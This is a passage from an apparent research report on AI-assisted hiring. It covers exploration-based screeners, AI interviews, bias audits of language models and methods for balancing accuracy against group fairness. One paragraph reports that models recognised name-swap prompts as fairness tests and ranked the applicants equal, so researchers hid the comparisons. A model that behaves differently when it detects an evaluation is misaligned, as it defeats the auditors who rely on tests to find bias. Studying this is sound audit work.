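In *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), Li, Raymond and Bergman built a résumé screener that scores applicants higher when its predictions about them are less certain. Suppose a model predicts that an economics graduate has a 20% chance of getting hired after an interview, give or take 3 points, and that a former army officer has a 15% chance, give or take 10. A conventional model would pick the economics graduate. Their screener would compare the upper ends of the two ranges, 23% and 25%, and pick the officer. If officers then did badly, the range would narrow and the screener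 would stop choosing them.

Li and colleagues applied this method to past applications to a large company. According to MIT Sloan, the data covered nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months, and the company had rejected about 95% of candidates at the résumé stage. Compared with the company's own choices, the exploring model selected a more diverse group of candidates who were more likely to be hired. Conventional models also improved on the company's hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

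This resembles the case in which two groups are equally good but one has less reliable scores. An important difference is that interviewing more officers teaches the company about officers in general, which helps it judge the next one, but does not remove the noise from one person's test score. Credit for uncertainty therefore makes sense for a company that hires repeatedly and records the results, but less sense for a small firm that fills one job a year.

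The study was a simulation in which the model did not decide who got an interview, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how applicants whom the company had turned away would have done. They also judged quality by whether a candidate would be hired, not by later performance, so any prejudice among the company's interviewers would affect that measure.

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested whether an AI interview adds information that résumés lack. They worked with micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of them were affiliated. In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. They were then randomly assigned to one of two sets of recruiters. One set saw a résumé and a keyword score, while the other also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager then interviewed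 the finalists without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. With only 140 finalists, the data are consistent with a true difference of about 1 to 34 percentage points.

The AI report helped most with applicants who had short records. Aka and colleagues used 4,372 earlier candidates to train models that predicted who would pass the final interview. Given one junior candidate who passed and one who failed, a model ranked the one who passed higher 62% of the time without the report and 79% of the time with it. For more senior candidates, the figure rose only from 78% to 86%. This may be partly because résumés are unreliable. In a second experiment, about 21% of the people who finished the AI interview had listed a required skill but could not demonstrate any ability in it.

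This is roughly what the model predicts when one group's scores become more reliable and the other's were already reliable, but the groups here differ in experience, not in race or sex. When the researchers ranked applicants by AI interview instead of résumé, those who rose furthest had 2.7 years of experience on average and those who fell furthest had 5.6, and those who rose were also younger. Age is a protected trait too, and because a shortlist has a fixed number of places, an improvement that helps women with short careers could hurt older applicants of both sexes.

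### AI interviews and the gap between women and men

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between them. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, and human recruiters made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and a standard test. They offered jobs to 9.73% of the 40,103 applicants in the AI group and 8.70% of the 13,557 in the human group. In the AI group, 5.42% of all applicants started work and were still employed a month later, compared with 4.62% in the human group. In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

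In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian attributes the result to "improved signal extraction". The AI interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in the human interviews. The statistical discrimination model shows how this could lead to more offers. The recruiters approved anyone they judged good enough, rather than filling a fixed number of places. When the bar is high, more reliable information lets more people show that they are above it. By the model's formula, raising reliability from 0.50 to 0.55 would be enough to increase the offer rate from 8.7% to about 9.7%.

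Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Recruiters gave AI interviews less weight than human ones, when they should have given them more if they thought them more reliable. Among applicants who came in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10 percentage point higher chance of an offer when a recruiter did the interview, but only 7 points when the AI did. Recruiters relied more on the language test after AI interviews. Human interviewers also ended many more interviews early because an applicant did not meet some requirement, so part of the increase in offers may come from more applicants finishing the interview.

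Jabarian and Henkel's main results compare AI interviews with human interviews, not women's offer rates with men's, so they don't show whether any gap changed. In a survey of applicants, 3.3% of those interviewed by AI said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. But only 14% of those sent the survey completed it, and applicants usually can't tell whether their score was too low. If AI interviews made scores more reliable for everyone, a gap could either narrow or widen under the model.

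*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) did compare groups. The researchers advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States, and 1,019 applicants answered five questions in a recorded interview. A commercial AI tool scored the transcripts, and professional recruiters scored the recordings using the same criteria. The table shows who would be in the top quarter under each set of scores. The ratios are calculated from each group's share of the people interviewed. "Minority" here means mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, and white and Asian applicants are the comparison group.

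| | Men's share | Women's selection rate ÷ men's | Minority share | Minority selection rate ÷ others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone interviewed | 59% | | 32% | |
| Top quarter by recruiters' scores | 62.9% | 0.85 | 30.3% | 0.92 |
| Top quarter by AI scores | 48.1% | 1.55 | 37.4% | 1.27 |

The AI scores reversed the gaps instead of closing them. The recruiters' shortlist shows no adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, but the AI's does, because the AI selected men at 0.64 times the rate of women, and white and Asian candidates at about 0.79 times the rate of minority candidates.

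Less noise can't explain this by itself. If the AI scores had measured the same qualities as the recruiters' scores but more reliably for everyone, they would have widened the recruiters' small gap in favour of men. The two sets of scores must therefore measure different qualities or contain different biases. The recruiters may have underrated women and the AI may have removed that error, as in the case where scores understate one group. Alternatively, the AI may have overrated women, or women may have given better answers.

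Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later to find out which scores were better. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with an average of about 44%. The difference for the recruiters' scores was 4 points, which fell to about 1 point after controlling for the AI score. The recruiters seem to have formed an impression early. Their scores for the first question correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later question, compared with about 0.5 for the AI, so the recruiters' later scores added little information.

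These results favour the AI, but they do not settle whether it scored women and men accurately. The AI score accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. Its lead over the recruiters was borderline significant for that outcome and clearer for the seniority of people's jobs. Other employers decided who got the new jobs, and they may have been biased. The AI score predicted outcomes about equally strongly for women and men, but it could do that and still break Cleary's rule if it were a few points too high for every woman.

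Collecting better information may also deter some groups more than others. When Avery and colleagues asked applicants only to confirm their interest, 85% did so, but just 40% completed a recorded interview. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. Aka and colleagues also found that women dropped out more often, by 1 to 2 percentage points. In the study by Avery and colleagues, the AI's higher scores for women more than made up for this. If the company had used the same interviews but relied on the recruiters' scores, those scores would have added to the disadvantage women already had from completing fewer interviews.

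*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports the opposite result from a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched a database of CVs by hand produced lists that were fairer between women and men than those from an AI system that matched candidates to jobs. When the recruiters deliberated more, their lists were fairer still. One possible reason for the opposite result is that CVs record job titles and career gaps, which may differ more between women and men than their answers to interview questions do.

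## How an AI evaluator is tested for bias, and what recent tests found

When an AI evaluator shortlists a smaller share of women than of men, the employer still has to find out whether the evaluator is at fault. It can experiment on the evaluator by changing or repeating applications, or compare outcomes for real groups of applicants. The two kinds of test detect different faults, and an unfair tool can pass either one.

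### Changing or repeating an application

In a name-swap test, a tester copies a résumé, changes only the name or pronouns, runs each copy through the evaluator and compares the scores. One pair proves little, because a language model's scores vary between runs and a name can also suggest someone's age or class, so testers use many résumés and names. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job postings, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Models answered yes or no to giving each applicant a phone interview. A pair shows a preference only when the two answers differ. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, said yes to only the white applicant in 953 pairs and to only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in the rate of yes answers.

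A consistency test scores the same application several times to show how much the scores vary by chance. In November 2026, Ul Haq and colleagues found that adding a name or a line about gender, ethnicity or origin pushed 4% to 15% of candidates out of GPT-6.1 Sol's top five, depending on the group, but rerunning the unchanged CVs typically pushed out 18%. A tester who ran each version only once could have mistaken this random variation for discrimination. Random variation can also hide a small bias, but JEV, the small model that chooses among fixed answers, was stable enough for the researchers to detect effects of less than 0.4 points out of 100.

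Consistent scores can still be useless. Laya, another small model in the same study, gave identical scores on every run but ranked suitable candidates above unsuitable ones only slightly more often than chance. Testers can check whether a model recognizes better candidates by changing the qualifications instead of the name. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of résumés in which one had everything the other had plus one to three more qualifications. GPT-5 picked the better résumé in 83% to 90% of pairs when they differed by one qualification, and in 98% or 99% when they differed by three. Most of its errors were refusals to choose, which do less harm than picking the weaker candidate if a person then decides.

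A name-swap test can also miss bias if it records only yes-or-no answers. In *Can AI Judge You?*, removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time. A bias that lowered scores by a similar amount could also leave the yes-or-no answers unchanged.

### What changing the name misses

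A name-swap test can't detect a proxy that stays the same in both copies. If the insurance company changes Maria's name to Mark, the career break remains on the résumé, and a model that marks down career breaks gives both copies the same low score. The test also can't detect a biased target, so the model trained on unfair supervisors' ratings would pass while rejecting capable women.

A résumé can reveal group membership even without a name. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés that stated the same language skills and differed only in a short section on community work, activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended ethnic background about 76% of the time, though with faint cues accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models. Even so, the models' suitability scores for minority applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 from those for otherwise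 identical Anglo applicants. But in a test with a Singaporean setting, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that similar cues affected results, favouring Chinese and Caucasian men.

A tester also has to vary the right traits. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) varied graduation dates, which indicate age, as well as names. It compared ten open models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Post-training made the models better at matching applicants to jobs, but also 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants. Changing only names associated with race and sex would not have revealed this effect on older applicants.

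A test before purchase may not detect biases that an AI evaluator develops later, as it learns from the results of its own choices. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at Princeton and Chicago in which language models assigned members of four invented ethnic groups to jobs and received feedback on each choice. Although all candidates were equally likely to succeed, the models developed stereotypes about the groups, and did so more readily than people had in the same game.

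### Comparing groups of applicants

To run a group test, the employer records each applicant's sex, race or age separately from the score and calculates the adverse impact ratio at each stage of selection. Once it knows how the people it hired performed, it can also compare error rates and check whether people from different groups with the same score did equally well, as Cleary's rule requires. These later checks take months or years and leave out everyone the employer rejected.

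Group tests use real applications, so they can detect the effect of a career break or a hobby that no tester thought to change. But selection rates alone aren't enough to distinguish bias from a real difference between groups, since a perfect scorer and a biased one can produce the same ratio of selection rates.

The four-fifths rule is also unreliable when there are few applicants. Suppose a branch of the insurance company has 20 male and 10 female applicants, and the AI passes 8 men and 3 women. The adverse impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule. Passing one more woman would have raised the ratio to 1, and passing one fewer would have lowered it to 0.5. The next table shows how often the rule gives the wrong answer when men and women are equally good. It compares a fair tool, which gives everyone a 40% chance of passing, with a biased tool, which gives men 40% and women 24%.

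| Applicants | Fair tool fails the rule for women | Biased tool passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 men, 10 women | 31% | 32% |
| 200 men, 100 women | 8% | 6% |
| 2,000 men, 1,000 women | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

With 30 applicants, the ratio is wrong nearly a third of the time in either direction. A name-swap test avoids this problem because the tester can make as many copies as needed.

An employer could combine results from many jobs to get a larger sample, but this may hide gaps in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues found that 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their group. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports that about 29,000 more applications from Asian applicants would have advanced if they had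 advanced at the same rate as those from the most-selected group for each position. A careful audit therefore needs both job-by-job and combined results.

### What experiments on language models found

Recent tests have had mixed results. *FAIRE*, a set of tests from April 2025, found small differences between men and women whose direction depended on the model and the profession. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no reliable differences in newer models. The table lists the main tests from 2026.

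| Test | Models | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, January | 20 models | 23,983 choices between a man and a woman | Chose women 56.4% of the time |
| Castleman and colleagues, February | Nine, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Equally qualified pairs for several jobs | Chose white men least often overall; negligible differences for GPT-5 |
| Gao and colleagues, June | 14, released from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 pairs by race for each model; 48,048 by sex for 13 of them | GPT-3.5 favoured white and male names by about 2 points; later models showed no gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 points and women by up to 5.8 |
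| Vohra and Ravikiran, September | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 | 40,726 requests on hiring, lending and medical triage | None of 36 planned comparisons was reliable |
| Bone and colleagues, September | Ten open models | 121,600 choices for each version of a model | Post-training reduced the chances of older applicants |
| Ul Haq and colleagues, November | GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | 572 CVs | No detectable effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on scores |
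| *Can AI Judge You?*, November | Four open models | 210 résumés with varied names | No overall effect of surnames linked to disadvantaged castes in India |

The model's age explains part of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 favoured white names slightly more than human employers did in the experiment with 108 large American companies, where the gap was 1.6 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected the earlier bias and later came closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but the researchers did not observe the training.

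Rozado's 56.4% covers 12 situations, including promotions and university admission but also organ transplants, asylum claims and newspaper articles, so it is not an estimate of bias in hiring. Each pair of documents appeared twice with the sexes exchanged, so the quality of the documents can't explain the result. Removing the line that stated each person's sex but keeping the names lowered the figure only to 54.1%. When selection was bad for the person, as in layoffs and evictions, the models chose women 48.7% of the time. Ethnicity made very little difference.

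Results also vary by occupation. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a November paper in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. Men and women received nearly equal screening scores on average, but women scored lower in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which ChatGPT's evaluations reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements, which may help explain such differences.

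An average can also hide large differences between individuals. In *Can AI Judge You?*, one model scored the same engineer's résumé 85 whether the name on it was Pooja Nadar or Pooja Duraisamy. After the researchers removed two qualifications, the model gave it 55 under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy. Nadar is a surname from the disadvantaged group, but in other examples that group's surname scored higher. The researchers picked these cases afterwards from many comparisons, so they may be noise rather than caste bias, but an applicant who lost 23 points because of her surname would still have good reason to complain.

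### How the question changes the result

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how testers ask for a decision. An earlier experiment by Rozado found that models favoured women when choosing between two résumés but scored men and women almost equally when rating résumés separately. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between résumés, minority applicants appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants. Once ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time. Models that had to choose mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and they favoured résumés with an extra section over those without it.

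Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and they are right if the ratio is meant to measure a stable dislike of some group. But an employer with one interview place left also forces the tool to choose, and that choice affects its applicants. Such an employer should test the tool the same way it plans to use it.

The order of candidates matters in other experiments too, though not always in the same direction. Rozado's models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time. In *Can AI Judge You?*, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Rozado recommends averaging several decisions with the candidates in random order, which reduces the effect of position but not a bias that is the same in every order.

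Vohra and Ravikiran looked at whether models recognise that they are being tested. When four identical applications differed only in names suggesting different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what such a request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of different quality, balanced so that each race had strong and weak applications equally often. The models still showed no reliable racial preference, although only 2% of their descriptions of these requests mentioned a fairness test.

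A finding of no bias is only informative if the test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their triage data, and their method recovered the larger ones but could not reliably detect the smallest. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but not smaller ones. These results are good evidence that the five models do not react strongly to names, but they don't show that the models judge merit well. GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable name effect, yet on résumés labelled as suitable or unsuitable, it scored a suitable candidate above an unsuitable one only about 64% of the time.

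### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Name-swap tests usually count any difference between the copies as a fault. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025) argues that this is sometimes wrong and gives the example of a synagogue hiring a rabbi. Google's Gemini advised that the synagogue must treat Catholic and Jewish applicants the same, although American law lets it require a Jewish rabbi. Anthropic's Claude wrongly answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

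The researchers call the ability to treat groups differently "difference awareness", and the ability to do so only when there is a reason "contextual awareness". They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions covering eight kinds of situation and tested ten models. Some questions had a factual or legal answer, while others, such as who may appropriately wear a Native American war bonnet, depended on values. Two models with almost perfect scores on ordinary fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on these questions. Telling models not to be biased, a common remedy, made their answers worse.

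The researchers say a résumé-screening model should treat sports teams such as women's and men's tennis alike, but that professional groups such as "Women in STEM" and "Men in STEM" have different connotations. A tester who swapped these two group names and required equal scores would be assuming that they mean the same thing. Fryer's admissions model would also fail a simple swap test that changed an applicant's race, because it is meant to interpret the same exam mark differently for applicants from different backgrounds.

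Name-swap tests are still useful despite the Stanford argument, since a name on an application for a job handling insurance claims gives no reason for a different score. But before running a test, someone has to decide which differences should count. Individual fairness requires the same decision when someone sets the distances between applicants. That decision is harder for questions that depend on values, because a model can score badly on them just by disagreeing with the people who wrote the answers.

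### Recruiters working with an algorithm

Most of these experiments use invented applicants. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, from March 2026, analysed 58,765 real searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The researchers compared the shares of women's and men's CVs that reached each list. A ratio of 1 between these shares means that women appeared in proportion to their share of the database.

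| Who produced the list | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Recruiters searching without recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who first looked at the recommendations | 0.854 |

Recruiters who used the algorithm thus produced more balanced lists than either the algorithm alone or recruiters without it. But they chose when to use it, partly based on how hard a job seemed to fill, so the searches with and without it may have differed in other ways. The ratios also compare contacted candidates with everyone in the database. If few women in the database were trained as electricians, a low ratio for electricians' jobs would not by itself show bias. Lists with more women drew slightly more positive replies from candidates, so there is no sign that balance made the matches less suitable, although Jobindex did not know who was eventually hired.

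Jobindex stopped asking new users for their sex in 2021 and removed names and photos from recruiters' search results, both to prevent discrimination. The researchers therefore had to infer many people's sex from their first names to check whether the lists were balanced, using data from about 600,000 users who had stated their sex. The method was about 99% accurate when it gave an answer, but it gave none for 5.5% of people. Without group data, nobody could have known that hiding sex from recruiters had not produced equal rates.

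### Whether an employer can do without group data

The third version of the claim was that nobody needs group results to know whether scores are fair. A name-swap test seems to support this only partly. It can reveal a fault without data on real applicants' groups, because the tester only needs to know which group a name suggests. But an evaluator that passes may still use proxies for group membership or predict a biased target.

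The company could instead compare each person's score with their later performance. Real scores are often wrong, so the errors can fall more on one group than another, which couldn't happen if every score were right and the measure of performance were sound. A small bias can't be detected from one person's result. Suppose predictions typically miss by 10 points in either direction on a 100-point scale, and the model also scores every woman 3 points too low. If one woman performs 3 points better than predicted, that doesn't show bias, because about three-quarters of predictions miss by more than that. To detect the bias, the company has to know each person's sex so that it can compare the average errors for men and women. With 400 of each, the averages would differ by 3 points, and chance would produce a difference that large only about twice in 100,000 tries.

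The company might find the fault without knowing applicants' sex by checking features one at a time. If people with career breaks consistently did better than predicted, it could correct the penalty for career breaks. This works when one feature causes most of the error, someone thinks to check it, and the company has hired enough people who have it. If the 3 points come from dozens of small cues in an interview transcript, no single feature will stand out.

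The third version therefore fails for any evaluator that makes mistakes, which includes every evaluator tested here. Selection rates aren't a complete test of bias either. They give a company reason to look for bias, but it needs outcomes, and sometimes blind grading, to learn whether bias exists. These checks don't require equal selection rates or showing the evaluator which group an applicant belongs to. An employer that rejects group balance as a goal still needs to record applicants' groups, whether or not the federal government continues to require it, to know whether its individual judgements are as accurate for women as for men.

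## Methods that pursue accurate selection and group balance together

An employer that keeps group records and finds a gap between groups can reduce it, while still trying to hire capable people, by recruiting more widely, changing what goes into its scores, picking a different model or changing how it turns scores into offers. Some of these methods use group membership only to plan the process, while others use it to decide about a particular applicant.

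Suppose a company has 137 places, and 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply. True quality follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, but B's average is half a standard deviation lower. The company has perfect scores, measured in standard deviations from A's average. It could fill the places in any of these ways:

| How the company fills 137 places | Hired from A and B | Adverse impact ratio | Average quality of hires |
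|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 1.28 | 100, 37 | 0.37 | 1.74 |
| One cut-off, after 1,000 more people from B apply | 80, 57 | 0.36 | 1.83 |
| Everyone above 1.5, then a lottery among scores from 1.0 to 1.5 | 99, 38 | 0.38 | 1.68 |
| Everyone above 1.5, then B first among scores from 1.0 to 1.5 | 70, 67 | 0.96 | 1.68 |
| Separate cut-offs, 1.49 for A and 0.99 for B | 69, 68 | 0.99 | 1.68 |

### Widening the applicant pool

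A company can advertise in new places, visit more colleges or drop an unnecessary degree requirement. It may use group data to decide where to look, but it scores everyone the same way, so similar applicants get the same result. In the second row of the table, another 1,000 people from B apply, similar to the first 1,000. B's share of the hires rises from 27% to 42%, and average quality rises too because the company has more people to choose from. Applicants with higher scores take the places of 20 people from A.

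The adverse impact ratio nevertheless falls slightly, because more competition raises the cut-off. A company that judged its recruitment drive by this ratio alone would wrongly conclude that the drive had failed.

The exploring résumé screener built by Li and colleagues widens the interview pool by selecting kinds of applicant the company knows little about. About 10% of the applicants whom human recruiters chose to interview were hired. Li and colleagues estimate that the figure would be 27% for the exploring model's choices and 32% for a conventional model's. These estimates assume that recruiters had no useful information beyond the data. Applicants passed by strict reviewers did little better than those passed by lenient ones, which supports this assumption. When two applicants have the same predicted success, the exploring model prefers the one whose prediction is less certain.

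### Choosing and weighting predictors

A company that combines several scores can change how much each one counts. In published averages, an ability test has a validity of 0.31 and a White–Black gap of 0.79, while a structured interview has a validity of 0.42 and a gap of 0.23. If the two scores are uncorrelated within each group, the most accurate weights give a combined validity of 0.52 and a gap of 0.65. Halving the test's weight cuts the gap to 0.49 but lowers validity only to 0.50. Dropping the test cuts the gap to 0.23 and validity to 0.42. Halving the weight loses little validity because small departures from the most accurate weights barely affect accuracy.

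Psychologists call a set of weights Pareto-optimal if no other set would improve one goal without making another worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, present an online tool that finds such weights for up to three goals, such as validity, a small gap between groups and low cost. They cite earlier work in which better weights increased the proportion of minority hires, doubling it in the best case, with the same expected performance. The employer uses group data to choose the weights but applies the same weights to everyone, so identical scores lead to identical results. Changing the weights still changes the ranking, and someone who is strong on the test and weak in the interview will rank lower.

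When a model uses thousands of predictors, nobody can review them one by one. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023) automated this review for recorded interviews in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*. They worked at HireVue, which sells interview software. Their data came from 32,989 applicants for teaching posts at one American organisation, which later rated the performance of 13,518 people it hired. The model used 16,285 predictors, mostly the presence or absence of particular words. Rottman and colleagues note that if managers rate men lower, a phrase like "my husband" can help a model predict ratings just because it suggests that the speaker is a woman.

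One procedure trains a model, removes the 100 predictors that add the most to the gaps between groups relative to what they add to the prediction, then retrains the model and repeats. Removing 1,000 predictors cut the gap between Black and white applicants' scores from 0.62 to 0.34 standard deviations and reduced validity from 0.56 to 0.51. Removing 4,000 nearly closed the gap, but validity fell to 0.42. The procedure can delete a word that is a good sign of teaching ability if one group also uses it more.

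### Searching among equally accurate models

Equally accurate models can select different people, so a company can train many and keep the one with the smallest difference between groups. For example, if most people with career gaps are women, the company that was considering Maria could hire more women without losing accuracy by choosing the model based on nursing experience instead of the one based on career gaps.

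*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company can almost always find such an improvement. Models that make the same number of errors can make them on different people, so the first model a company builds is unlikely to have the smallest possible gap between groups. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* adds that the company can start searching earlier, when it chooses what type of model to train.

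*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) argues that a company can stop a search like this when the expected reduction in the gap no longer justifies training another model. This responds to critics who object that the search need never end. Suppose the gaps of equally accurate models follow a bell curve with an average of 10 percentage points and a standard deviation of 2. The best of 10 models will have a gap of about 7 points, the best of 100 about 5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.5, so the last 900 models reduce the gap by less than the first 10 do.

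A company could see the same figures if every model had a true gap of 10 points and the differences were only measurement noise, so it has to check the model it selects on people it did not use in the search. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) tested a procedure that keeps the model with the smallest gap out of 100 and rejects the rest. On Adult, a set of US census records used to predict income, the gap was still significantly smaller on new data for every type of model tested, although some models became less accurate. Some rejected models had even smaller gaps on the new data. The paper concludes that it may be unwise to punish a company for rejecting a model that later proves less discriminatory, since this can happen in an honest search.

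Results on past data also don't guarantee balance between groups in each job. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from its models, but Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in some positions even though the overall recommendation rates were close (58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic, 53.3% for Asian and 52.5% for Black applicants).

Once the company has chosen a model, two applicants with the same file get the same score. A man who would have got the job under the gap model may complain that the company rejected that model because of its effect on women. But he can't say that the nursing model is less accurate, and he had no particular claim to be assessed with the gap model. This makes searching easier to reconcile with individualised evaluation than most other methods. Searching becomes less useful as evaluation improves, because more accurate models have fewer errors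 to redistribute, and perfect models would all select the same people.

### Training under a fairness constraint

Instead of picking from finished models, a developer can penalise gaps during training. An ordinary model learns by making its prediction errors as small as possible. Rottman and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the difference between each group's average score and the overall average, so that the model minimises

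prediction error + α × size of the weights + β × differences between group averages

The middle term is a standard way to keep a model from fitting noise. A higher β produces smaller gaps but lower accuracy. The table compares this method with removing predictors. The last three columns are in standard deviations, and the final column shows how much the model overpredicted Black instructors' ratings relative to white instructors'.

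| Version of the model | Validity | Black–White score gap | Score gap between people under 40 and others | Overprediction for Black instructors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 predictors removed | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 4,000 predictors removed | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Penalty with β = 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Penalty with β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
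| Penalty with β = 100 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.42 |

The penalty works better because it can reduce a predictor's weight without deleting it. With the heaviest penalty, the higher scorer of two random people would be the better performer about 66 times in 100, compared with 69 for the unadjusted model. This is a small loss of accuracy for almost closing the gaps by race and age. But the adjusted model breaks Cleary's rule, since a Black instructor now gets lower ratings on average than a white instructor with the same score. Rottman and colleagues point out that this is desirable if the gap in ratings comes from biased measurement, and less desirable if it reflects real performance. They can't tell which is true from their data, because their only measure of performance was a single rating of instructor quality. They also relied on software to guess applicants' groups from names and video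 stills, and it was right about ethnicity 87% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic. They proved that when a model can't see race, the best possible compromise between performance and group balance is to rank people by

expected performance + λ × probability of belonging to the minority group

where λ is larger when the required balance is stricter. The model has to guess each person's group from the rest of the file. Suppose λ is 10 points and the company wants to hire more women. A man with a nursing degree, a career gap and a place on a softball team has an expected performance of 65, and his résumé looks 98% likely to be a woman's, so he gets 74.8. A woman with an expected performance of 70 whose résumé looks only 10% likely to be a woman's gets 71. He now ranks above her, although she is the better candidate and belongs to the group the company wanted to help.

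In one set of simulations, raising the required adverse impact ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 cut validity from 0.48 to 0.37. When the required ratio was 0.7 or higher, more than 20% of the minority applicants whom an unconstrained model had selected lost their places. The constrained scores broke Cleary's rule in 90% of 4,320 simulation runs with various settings. Zhang and colleagues also found bias by this rule in data from a Fortune 500 company where the two groups performed almost equally well.

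Validity fell more than in the HireVue study, probably in part because these simulations had only five predictors. A model with 16,285 predictors has many more ways to replace a predictor that widens the gap. In both studies, two people with identical files get the same score regardless of group, but a person's score can depend on how closely they resemble other members of a group.

Developers can also change the training data instead of the training method. In another part of the article, the researchers used 2,501 applications to a service company that had passed 60% of white, 46% of Black and 37% of Hispanic applicants. They added copies of successful Black and Hispanic applicants' records, or made up similar ones, until all three groups had the same pass rate in the training data. For the most accurate type of model, this raised the ratio of Black to white selection rates only from 0.72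 to 0.75, and the ratio of Hispanic to white rates from 0.61 to 0.65. Accuracy at predicting the company's own decisions fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. Equalising the pass rates had little effect because the data still contained the features that distinguished the groups.

### Lotteries and score bands

If small differences in scores mean little, a company can treat everyone within a range of scores, or band, as equal. It hires everyone above the band and fills the remaining places by lottery among the people in it. The company needs only the scores and some idea of how precise they are. Everyone in the band has the same chance, whichever group they belong to, but the edges are still sharp. If the band runs from 1 to 1.5, someone who scores 1.01 has the same chance as someone who scores 1.49, while someone who scores 0.99 has none.

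A lottery does little for group balance. In the third row of the opening table, each person in the band has about a 35% chance of selection, but the band contains 92 people from A and 44 from B, so B ends up with 38 places instead of 37. Average quality falls to 1.68, the same as with separate cut-offs, because the scores in this example are perfect and the lottery ignores real differences between people. With noisier scores, it would ignore less, but a company would still have a better reason to use a lottery to break near-ties fairly than to close a gap between groups.

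Bands affect the gap much more if the company hires from B first within them. B then gets 67 places and A gets 70. Everyone from B in the band gets a place, while someone from A with the same score has about a 4% chance. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in computer science called the reject option, which changes decisions only where a model is least certain. The method leaves decisions about people with very high scores unchanged, but group membership can decide the result for those near the cut-off.

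### Separate cut-offs for each group

The most direct method is to set a different cut-off for each group. Ranking people within their own group and hiring the same share of each has the same effect. The company needs to know every applicant's group when it decides, but it can then choose the selection rates exactly. With cut-offs of 1.49 and 0.99, it hires about 6.9% of each group.

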